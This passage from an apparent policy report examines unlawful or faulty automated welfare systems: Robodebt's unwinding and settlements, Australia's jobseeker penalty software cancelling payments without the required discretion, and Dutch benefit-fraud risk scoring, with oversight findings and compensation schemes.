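The government changed course only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised Human Services in March 2019 that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income varied. The department chose to recalculate the debt from other evidence rather than defend averaging in court, hoping that a debt of zero would end the case before a judge could rule on the method. But it also followed the lawyers' suggestion to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion.

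In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the period. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*. On 27 November 2019 the court declared, with both sides' consent, that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that Ms Amato owed a debt. Although the declaration covered only her case, its reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone.

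Eight days earlier, on 19 November, Stuart Robert, the minister for government services, had announced that the department would stop raising debts solely on this basis. Lawyers for people with Robodebts filed a class action the same day.

### What stopped and what continued

The government stopped accepting averaging as sufficient proof of a debt and repaired the rest of the system. Services Australia still had the tax data and continued to review discrepancies, but it now needed other evidence, such as payslips or bank statements.

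The agency had no plan for unwinding the old debts. Michael Manthorpe, by then the Ombudsman, explained in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (2021) that it had not recorded which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to go through files by hand to find them. He thought the agency should have frozen recovery on every debt in the programme while they did so. But it went on collecting many of them, partly because its computer systems could not handle a full freeze, as Sadler reported in *ServicesAus' tech systems made robodebt worse*. It also did not write promptly to everyone with a debt, so some people kept paying without knowing that their debts were in doubt.

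The government agreed to refunds only when it faced defeat in the class action. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose the unjust enrichment claim. On 29 May, more than six months after the halt, the government announced that it would refund repayments on any debt based wholly or partly on averaging and cancel any remaining balance. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

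Almost a year later, Manthorpe found that the agency had not yet worked out how to refund some people who had lost tribunal appeals in decisions that themselves relied on averaging. Staff had also used averaging before 2015, and people with those older debts had to ask for a review. The agency could raise a refunded debt again if it found better evidence. That is defensible where somebody really was overpaid, but Manthorpe wanted the agency to say clearly whether it intended to do so.

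### Two settlements

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The New Daily (2023) put the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was compensation. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence the claimants did not have when they settled, and their lawyers challenged the agreement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

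A Federal Court judge approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to SBS News (2026). About 125,000 people had registered, for an average of A$3,800 each. With legal and other costs, the settlement comes to A$548.5 million. SBS News puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to combine both settlements with the A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts, so most of it is money the government had no lawful basis to claim.

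The compensation payments needed their own legislation. In September 2026 the government proposed to exempt them from tax and from benefit income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, compensation for a false welfare debt might have reduced the recipient's welfare payments. Parliament had passed the bill by 18 September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). A dispute over the litigation funder's share was still before the courts in late August, when the funder appealed, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

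### Who answered for it

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 not to investigate. After complaints, an inspector found that the head of the anti-corruption body had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired judge reconsidered the referrals, and an investigation began in April 2025.

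The National Anti-Corruption Commission's report, published in March 2026, found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial.

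The anti-corruption investigation found that the other four people, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, did not engage in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had taken a harsher view of Campbell, finding that she told staff in January 2017 to stop responding to a request for legal advice and later told PwC not to deliver its written report, in both cases to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. When the anti-corruption investigators asked PwC for a record of any such instruction to the firm, it produced eight documents, none of which mentioned one.

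Morrison's defence is that his department misinformed him. He testified that officials told him averaging was an established practice. The Royal Commission rejected that evidence as untrue, and he called its findings against him "wrong, unsubstantiated", according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. The anti-corruption body was more sympathetic and blamed the departments' shortcomings for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. Morrison welcomed this and said ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, as quoted in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*. His defence is persuasive for the cabinet proposal, which left out averaging, but less so for the brief he had signed a month earlier, which said the law would have to change.

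Robert said he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme. The Royal Commission found that he had moved less promptly than he claimed, and that Renee Leon, who succeeded Campbell at Human Services, had taken the first steps, according to passages read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

Officials defended averaging as the best evidence available when a claimant had supplied nothing better. They could point out that Human Services had used it for years and that the Ombudsman had accepted the results. But staff had previously used it only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement that it reflected their real earnings. The Royal Commission acknowledged that some people did owe money, but nobody knows how many of those debts would have covered the cost of collecting them.

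The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of them addressing ways in which warnings had been lost. It recommended that officials attach legal advice to cabinet proposals and, within three months of receiving a draft advice, either have it finalised or record why not. It also recommended that departments tell senior staff about significant tribunal rulings, that public servants have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. These measures would make it harder to hide a legal problem, but none would require an agency to set an end date for a system or an error rate at which it must stop. Australia still lacked such a requirement when its system for penalising jobseekers came under scrutiny.

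## Australia's jobseeker penalty system: found unlawful, paused and restarted

Australia uses the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules and software, to penalise unemployed people who miss tasks required for their benefits. It began in July 2018, while Robodebt was still running. Unlike Robodebt, the framework had a proper legal basis, because parliament had written its penalties into the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. But part of it became unlawful in April 2022 because parliament changed one of the penalties and officials did not update the software. The government began pausing penalties in July 2024 and restarted two of them on 26 October 2026.

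The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the main computer system. Services Australia, the agency that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits and decides whether to cut them. For most people, a contracted employment services provider sets the tasks and checks whether they are done.

### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Jobseekers must meet what the government calls mutual obligations, which include agreeing to a job plan, looking for a minimum number of jobs and attending appointments. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a person who misses one without a valid reason, such as illness or domestic violence, gets a demerit point from their provider and moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. After the third demerit, the provider interviews the person to check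 whether the tasks are suitable, and after the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. A person found incapable of meeting the requirements returns to the Green Zone, but one whom Services Australia finds capable enters the Penalty Zone.

In the Penalty Zone, a jobseeker loses one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks, reapply and start again at the beginning of the zone. A jobseeker leaves the zone after three months without a failure. In 2025 the main jobseeker payment was usually between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, below an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

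People can also lose money without reaching the Penalty Zone. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* describes the more common way this happens. After missing a task, a person has five business days to give a valid reason or make up for it. Otherwise DEWR suspends the payment and notifies them of a "reconnection requirement", which may be as simple as contacting their provider. If they meet it within four weeks, they get the suspended money back in full. If not, their payment may be cancelled. A person who refuses a suitable job, or loses one through their own conduct, can also have their payment cancelled and go four weeks without money, even if they have no demerits.

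| Point in the process | What people decided | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed task in the Green or Warning Zone | A provider judged whether there was a valid reason | Kept the demerit record and the person's zone |
| Fifth demerit | A Services Australia official judged whether the person could meet the requirements | Moved the person into the Penalty Zone |
| Third failure in the Penalty Zone | An official judged whether there was a reasonable excuse and recorded the failure | Cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded it |
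| Missed reconnection deadline | Staff judged any reason the person offered in time | Counted the four weeks and cancelled the payment |

### The change from "must" to "may"

Until 2022 the law gave officials no choice about the penalty for a third failure. The Act's text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2019) lists the main penalties under the heading "Compliance action that must be taken for particular failures". Section 42AF(2) required an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse to reduce or cancel the payment. The software matched that rule because the official had nothing left to decide after rejecting the excuse.

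An amending act that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to each person's failure. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

In practice, officials did not consider the person's circumstances before a payment was cancelled. They still decided only whether to accept the person's excuse, and the software cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded the failure. By 4 July 2024, when the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused these cancellations, 964 people had lost their payments in this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. An official who had considered the circumstances might still have cancelled some of the payments, so DEWR later had to review them one by one.

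The software cancelled another 45 people's payments under section 42AM, which covers missed reconnection deadlines, after DEWR's secretary, the department's most senior official, had decided to pause cancellations. The decision could not take effect until someone changed the software.

### Why the checks missed the fault

The misunderstanding began while officials were drafting the amendment. The policy team, then in DEWR's predecessor, thought the new wording gave existing practice a better legal basis. It assumed that the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the wording meant. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the lawyers had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

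Services Australia nearly identified the problem in April 2021, when its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was critically important to meet. After the meeting, the department repeated that it did not intend to change any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The government introduced the bill a month later.

After the law changed, both agencies ran quality checks that were unlikely to find the fault. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, which nobody had updated. Its other checks mostly concerned how providers and officials had handled individual cases. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the law did not support, but they too assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Random sampling might have exposed Robodebt's errors, but it would have found nothing wrong here if the checkers had compared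 each cancellation with the office manual instead of the Act.

The Ombudsman advises agencies to test automated systems starting from the legislation, retest them after each modification and monitor them for as long as they are in use. Many agencies retest only when they modify the software. Doing so would not have helped in April 2022, because the law changed while the software stayed the same.

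Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023, 17 months after the amendment, while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The lawyers finalised their advice in September, six months after the draft and twice the three months recommended by the Robodebt Royal Commission.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it unclear whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it heard of the risk, but he considered the March draft enough to act on. He wrote that by waiting, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to jobseekers. DEWR did not announce the July pause at the time and first briefed his office in late November 2024.

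### Errors in zones and dates

The software also failed to follow its own rules. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff found that the software had kept some people in the Penalty Zone too long since the framework began. Policy changes in December 2020 led to a second error with the same effect, and the two errors affected 1,165 people in total. DEWR released fixes in August and September 2023, more than three years after it found the first error. Those fixes caused a third error, which left people in the Penalty Zone after officials removed a demerit. As a result, 73 people received 99 wrongful penalties.

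In May 2024 DEWR discovered a fourth error, also dating from 2018. The software had put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they belonged there.

The fifth error probably affected many more people. When DEWR introduced a grace period before suspension in December 2020, the software began counting the four weeks for reconnection from the notice of the missed task instead of the notice of the reconnection requirement. This gave people two fewer days to respond. DEWR noticed the error only in September 2024, while making other changes.

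The consultancy Deloitte examined the whole system for DEWR between December 2024 and June 2025. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte could not give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions and found the software increasingly unstable. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) replaced an earlier version that had errors in its citations and reference list, and in October Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR for the quality of its final report. The firm maintained that the corrections to the statement did not affect its findings. DEWR accepted the central finding, acknowledging that neither the 2018 launch nor the 2022 changes had properly translated the law into decisions and software.

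### The safeguard that parliament ordered

As a protection against failures of this kind, the 2022 act required the secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of legal rules for the use of technology in employment services. The rules had to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. Employment minister Stuart Robert, who had announced the end of Robodebt's averaging in 2019, told parliament that the rules would give greater assurance that the services were ethical.

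DEWR drafted the rules and consulted on them in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, the secretary deferred them to avoid a clash with government-wide work on automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman understood this reason but rejected it because DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later. Parliament had set no deadline for the rules and no consequence for delay. In September 2026, more than four years after the act took effect, DEWR consulted on another draft. It was still considering the responses when the first penalties restarted.

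In his August 2025 report, the Ombudsman made seven recommendations. The first was that DEWR should not resume cancellations under section 42AF(2) until it had corrected the errors and had policies, processes and systems that would keep the decisions lawful. The second was to issue the Digital Protections Framework. The other five asked DEWR and Services Australia to

- write down who is responsible for checking automated systems when a law is being drafted
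- train decision-makers every year in administrative law
- check continuously that the framework complies with the law
- plan how to find and correct errors on a large scale
- fix harmful faults quickly and tell the Ombudsman about them.

DEWR accepted all seven recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. The recommendations include a condition for restarting one type of penalty, but they do not specify what error rate or legal doubt would require DEWR to stop again.

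The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published in December, examined the remedy for people whose payments Services Australia had cancelled and the decisions that employment providers make. Its two main findings were that oversight of providers was ineffective and that remediation was unfair (International Ombudsman Institute, *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds employment provider oversight ineffective and remediation unfair*). DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it.

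### The pause, one provision at a time

DEWR paused individual decisions as doubts about them arose and never switched off the whole framework. According to the dates it lists, a year passed between the first pause and the last.

| Decision | Section of the Act | Start of pause | Position after 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 42AF(2)(d) | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
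| Cancellation for missing the reconnection deadline | 42AM | 24 September 2024 | Restarted |
| Cancellation for leaving or losing a job through one's own conduct | 42AH | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment for persistent failures | 42AF(2)(c) | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Suspension for refusing suitable work | 42AG(1)(a) | 5 July 2025 | Restarted |
| Cancellation for refusing suitable work | 42AG(1)(b) | 5 July 2025 | Still paused |

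Ordinary suspensions for missed tasks continued throughout. The Antipoverty Centre, which campaigns for people on benefits, pointed out in *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties* that a person could now remain suspended indefinitely, because cancellation no longer ended the suspension. It saw little difference between an indefinite suspension and a cancellation. One important difference is that suspended people can recover the missing money by reconnecting, whereas after a cancellation they usually have to make a new claim. But someone who cannot reach the provider or does not understand the notice has no income in either case.

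### Compensation by application

DEWR used a government compensation scheme for defective administration to repay the 964 people, because limits on arrears left no practical way to repay them under social security law. In December 2025 the government set aside money for a wider group. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers two further kinds of decision. The first is cancellation for refusing or losing work, from April 2022 to the end of 2025, where the decision-maker may not have used the required discretion. The second is cancellation for missing the reconnection deadline, from December 2020 to the end of 2025, where the software generally acted too early.

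DEWR began emailing people in batches in October 2026 to invite them to apply. It aims to decide each application within 90 days. A written statement will usually be enough for someone claiming only the lost benefit, but claims of more than A$250 for other losses need evidence. An invitation does not guarantee payment, unlike Robodebt's refunds, which covered everyone who had repaid a debt based on averaging.

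Estimates of the number of people affected vary widely. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026), a very brief report, says the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply. DEWR planned to send the invitations over several months, so this is probably the number it intends to invite. Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally.

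DEWR's figure for the number of people harmed is compatible with the larger number of cancellations. Welfare groups say that more than 80,000 payments a year were ending under the reconnection rule and related penalties before the pause, which would mean roughly 300,000 cancellations from December 2020 to September 2024. That is a fair estimate of how many cancellations may have been unlawful. Many of the people affected probably lost nothing, because they had stopped responding after finding a job or moving to another payment, and DEWR says it will take both possibilities into account. Its figure is a guess, and it leaves out people who lost money but do not appear in its data as likely victims.

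### The case for restarting

In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), DEWR promised that payment reductions and cancellations would not resume until it could clearly demonstrate that the process was lawful. It also announced money for human decision-makers, who would consider matters such as homelessness and family violence before reducing or cancelling a payment for missed obligations.

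The following August, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026), the secretary set out the conditions for a partial restart. It required successful system testing and other checks, and he had to be satisfied that decisions and software would follow the law. He confirmed the restart on 19 October, a week before it took effect.

DEWR says its software now counts the four weeks from the correct date and sends the reconnection notices as intended. The notices explain why the person received them, what to do and by when, and how to ask for a review. DEWR says it resumed the cancellation decisions "on the basis of this work". These changes address the fault that DEWR identified in 2024, and an outsider could verify the date calculation with a few test cases. But DEWR's account does not include test results, so jobseekers have to trust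 DEWR that the repair works.

Correcting the dates is not enough to fix the other cancellations and the reductions, because the law requires a person to exercise judgement in those decisions. Duggan said they would stay paused until human decision-making was in place, probably in the first quarter of 2027, and promised a progress report before the end of 2026. After the October restart, DEWR still expected them to resume in early 2027.

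### The case against

Five organisations on DEWR's advisory group for the framework opposed the restart. They include the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which had warned about Robodebt in 2016, and the national Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal service. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they said that DEWR had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions and had left most of their questions unanswered, including whether the suspensions were lawful. They also said that callers routinely waited more than three hours on the helpline for people with penalties. Someone with four weeks to reconnect could lose their payment because of these waits.

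ACOSS objected that the penalties had returned before the Digital Protections Framework existed. The legal service said 46 per cent of the people who lost payments unlawfully between April 2022 and July 2024 were Indigenous. All five groups want the government to abolish the compliance framework, including its suspensions, so better test results would not have won their support. Their complaint about missing evidence is still valid, because DEWR had promised a clear demonstration.

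The most serious objection, made in The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), is that the restarted rules allow DEWR to cancel a payment without human oversight. DEWR could reply that it promised to remove automation only "where required by law", and that it regards wrong dates, not missing discretion, as the fault in the reconnection cancellations. But the December statement also promised that somebody would consider a person's circumstances before any cancellation for missed obligations, and most jobseekers would not expect an exception for missed reconnection deadlines. That exception may also cover most of the caseload, since the unlawful cancellations under section 42AF(2) came to only about 430 a year, compared with the 80,000 that the groups cite.

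In response to the general concern, DEWR said that IT changes, better guidance and training were being put in place (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Its website also says that the secretary will immediately stop any type of decision if he has reasonable concerns about its legality. That standard is stricter than the one DEWR applied in 2023 and 2024, but the secretary decides what counts as reasonable. The Antipoverty Centre says that the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, refused to say whether she was confident that the system was lawful.

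### What a sunset clause would have changed

A sunset clause could have applied either to the penalties or to the software that imposes them. Provisions of the Act such as section 42AF set out the penalties, while section 6A separately lets the secretary use computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the secretary's own.

If parliament had given the penalties five years from July 2018, they would have expired on 1 July 2023 unless legislators renewed them. The outside lawyers had not yet noticed the missing discretion, and the Robodebt report was still a week away. Legislators would probably have renewed the penalties on the department's assurance, much as the US Congress renewed section 215 in 2011. The fault itself arose when parliament reconsidered these provisions in 2022. Renewal bills often carry amendments too, and each amendment can leave the software applying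 an old version of the law.

It would have been more useful for permission to automate a penalty to lapse whenever parliament amended the section of law it was based on. The automatic cancellations would then have had to stop on 8 April 2022 until somebody had compared the software with the new wording. DEWR's officials believed at the time that nothing had changed, so someone from outside the department would have had to make the comparison.

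Officials could easily have handled the 964 cancellations without the software in the meantime, since there were only about 36 a month and an official was already looking at each case. Cancellations for missed reconnection deadlines would be much harder to handle without it. At 80,000 a year, staff would have to decide about 1,500 cases a week, and DEWR would be under pressure to get the software approved again quickly.

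The wrong reconnection dates stayed in the software for almost four years. A fixed expiry date, with a check against the Act before each renewal, might have exposed the error sooner. The expiry would also need to disable the code, since the software cancelled 45 people's payments after the secretary had ordered a pause.

One advantage of putting a sunset clause on the penalties rather than the software is that legislators would have had to vote on whether the penalties were worth keeping. ACOSS says that cancellations do nothing to help people find work. The pause gave the government more than two years to test that claim by comparing how people looked for work with and without the threat of cancellation. The secretary now decides when each penalty returns, and he only has to be satisfied that it is lawful, whether or not it works.

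## Dutch benefit-fraud scoring: national systems stopped late, a city pilot stopped early

Robodebt and Australia's jobseeker penalties applied fixed rules, so anyone with the law and the right payslips could show when a result was wrong. Dutch agencies have used software at an earlier step, to choose whom to check. Faults in this scoring are hard to find because the people selected seldom learn that they were scored, and an official makes the decision that follows.

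Three Dutch benefit-fraud scoring systems ended between 2019 and 2023. The tax authority scored childcare and housing benefit claims for more than six years. SyRI pooled records from several agencies until a court ruled against it in 2020, about six years after it gained a legal basis. Amsterdam dropped a model for screening welfare applications after a three-month live trial.

### How the tax authority scored claims

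Childcare benefit covers part of what Dutch parents pay for registered care. About 583,000 households received it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, pays first and checks later, so a mistake can grow into a large debt before anyone notices. Paying first also leaves room for fraud. One criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money.

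In 2013, when that fraud was in the news, staff at Toeslagen built a risk classification model. The fullest account of how it worked is the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister. Once a month the model scored each draft decision on childcare and housing benefit between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent were below 0.2. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. There was no fixed threshold, so a family's chance of a check depended partly on how many officials were free that month.

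The developers first trained the model on claims that staff had already judged correct or incorrect, to find which features were associated with errors. For childcare, these included the type of care, the distance between home and the childcare address, income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, and the number of children. Parents who paid only a small share of the cost tended to score high, because staff had found more errors in such claims. The developers later added the results of checks that the model had triggered, which can reinforce a bias because officials find errors mainly where they look. They also added some randomly chosen claims, a sensible precaution against this.

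One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch, while someone with only a foreign nationality got a higher score. The ministry said the indicator was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in officials' experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes. Toeslagen dropped it for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for housing benefit after April 2019, because it had lost most of its predictive value. The developers therefore had a working test for when to drop an indicator, but it measured only whether the indicator helped to find errors, not whether its use was lawful. The ministry later drew attention to another indicator related to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number. Recent immigrants usually have newer numbers.

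In late 2019 Toeslagen showed an advisory committee who had received the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit. Foreign nationals, city residents, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented. The ministry said this was partly because low-income families receive the largest benefits, so their mistakes cost more, but it conceded that it could not rule out bias.

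### From a high score to full repayment

The officials who checked a claim knew neither its score nor why the model had selected it, so a high score could not prejudice them. During the check, new applicants could go without money for one month to several months, and existing claimants kept their old amount but did not get any increase they had asked for. If an official found something wrong, the parent had to send documents. When a parent did not send them, or Toeslagen lost or misfiled them, officials wrongly cut the benefit.

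Until October 2019, Toeslagen and the country's highest administrative court interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill had no right to any benefit for that year, so a small shortfall could lead to a large debt. Suppose a parent had a bill of €12,000, a benefit of €10,000 and a share of €2,000, and could prove that she had paid €1,500 of her share. If her benefit were reduced in proportion to the €11,500 she could account for, it would be €9,583 and she would owe €417. Under the strict interpretation, she would owe the full €10,000. If officials decided that a debt was due to intent or gross negligence, the parent also could not get an ordinary payment plan.

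For many families in the childcare-benefit affair, the model was not the cause of their problems. From 2013, a separate team investigated suspected fraud through childminding agencies, and Toeslagen stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who had used a suspect agency. Retiring the model in 2015, for example, would have spared some families a check but would not have ended the group investigations or the strict reading of the law.

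The tax authority also kept a list called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. From 2013, officials across the organisation used it to record people they suspected of fraud, often on thin evidence, and it came to hold more than 270,000 names. People did not know they were on it. An entry could lead to extra checks or the refusal of a payment plan, and it could affect someone for years.

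### Seven years from the first doubts to the end

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The deputy national ombudsman questions the nationality indicator, and accepts that it is not discriminatory in design but warns that it could be in effect |
| April 2017 | A tip-off about the use of nationality reaches the data protection authority |
| July 2017 | The tax authority tells the data protection authority that it holds no data on dual nationality and does not select people for checks by nationality |
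| 2017 | The national ombudsman finds that Toeslagen has treated parents with disproportionate harshness |
| April 2019 | The head of Toeslagen admits that the 2017 answers were wrong or incomplete |
| November 2019 | Toeslagen stops using the model |
| February 2020 | The tax authority closes FSV after press reports about it |
| July 2020 | Toeslagen's managers retire the model, and the data protection authority publishes its findings |

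Toeslagen stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the officials who checked the selected claims to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. No test of accuracy or fairness had triggered the halt. Managers made the halt permanent eight months later because nobody had properly described the model's privacy risks, which European data protection law requires. They approved that description in March 2021, 16 months after Toeslagen stopped using the model.

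The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that Toeslagen had processed nationality unlawfully by keeping data on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, using nationality in the model, and using it to look for organised fraud. It also considered the last two discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million for these violations in 2021, and €3.7 million over FSV in 2022.

Toeslagen had evaluated its model several times, but mainly to see whether the software worked, how staff handled the cases and how much money the checks brought in. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, staff began asking in 2018 whether the model as a whole was serving its purpose, but only did so in earnest at the end of 2019. A review clause would have changed little if reviewers had kept to those earlier questions.

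The tax authority still planned to use software to select claims. Its plan for 2021 included a "treatment choice model" that would pick out unusual claims and help staff decide how to respond, for example with advice, a letter or a correction. This model would be a replacement in the sense used for Ana's agency, although its purpose was gentler.

### The repair operation in 2026

A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned over it a month later. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. About 69,500 parents applied before registration closed at the end of 2023.

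By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of these parents, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to parliament. It had paid them just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation, an average of about €40,400 per parent. The whole operation, including debt relief, practical support, other schemes and administration, had cost about €6.9 billion, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total.

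Parents whose losses exceeded the basic payment can claim for further damage, such as a lost home, lost income or poor health. These claims are now the slowest part of the compensation process. Only about 3,300 parents had completed theirs by March 2026. By June more than 20,000 had applied, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) puts the eventual number at about 26,000. The original committee would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government has been moving parents to its own online service or to a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where parents tell their story to a volunteer writer.

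The online service can make an offer within about a month, while the foundation takes three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that four in five parents still choose the foundation, which is understandable after years of trying to get an official to listen to them. The foundation was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. At 675 a month, it would settle roughly 10,000 claims in the 15 months that remained. The same number would take until the middle of 2029 at 300 a month.

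In October the junior minister, Sandra Palmen, was still resisting a postponement, but the operation was expected to miss its target, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). She told parliament that each extra year would cost about €200 million.

The repair may also have to cover more people. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. A week later, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The ruling concerns one family, but many others could bring similar claims. *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*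 (2026) describes the progress of separate measures the government already has for young people whom the authorities removed from affected families.

### Why the repair has outlasted the software

Toeslagen could stop the model by moving a team of officials to other work. Repairing the harm requires assessors to establish what happened to each family, often ten years ago, from poor records. The tax authority's mailing records, for instance, can show that it sent a standard letter, but not whether the parent answered or what officials did with the reply. Assessors therefore rely heavily on the parent's own account. Files run from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand. In 2025 staff took an average of 91 days to redact other people's details and release a file, though they had halved that time by early 2026.

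The agency used a fast first test to pay clear cases early, but it missed 14,805 parents who were accepted after the full assessment. They make up a third of all recognised victims.

Parents who waited too long for a decision went to court. By the end of 2025 judges had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case within a set period, and it had missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases, nearly four in five. Each missed deadline can lead to penalty payments, but in June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, concluded that these were no longer an effective incentive. A legal deadline has little effect if the agency lacks the staff to meet it, and a law that sets an end date for a wind-down carries the same risk.

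The generous minimum payment has also become controversial. The newspaper NRC found that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). NRC based this on seven people close to the assessments and on internal emails and memos. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), Hart van Nederland's summary of NRC's findings, reports that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

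Palmen called the account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that nobody can tell from the mailing records who was a victim, and that finding out would require repeating every full assessment, which she refuses to do because the government promised parents certainty. She is right about the records, but for the same reason the ministry can't show that NRC's figure is wrong. After so many years, no method would have sorted the cases accurately at a reasonable cost. Paying some people too much was probably better than making everyone wait for proof, but compensation would have been much easier to start if the government had recorded which claims the model and the fraud team handled.

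### SyRI and the court ruling

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let agencies combine their files to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Its legal basis was an amendment to the act that organises the Dutch work and income agencies, as described in ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*. Agencies could use 17 broad categories of data, including tax, housing, education, debts and benefits. A group of agencies chose an area, usually a poor neighbourhood, and asked the social affairs ministry to run a project there.

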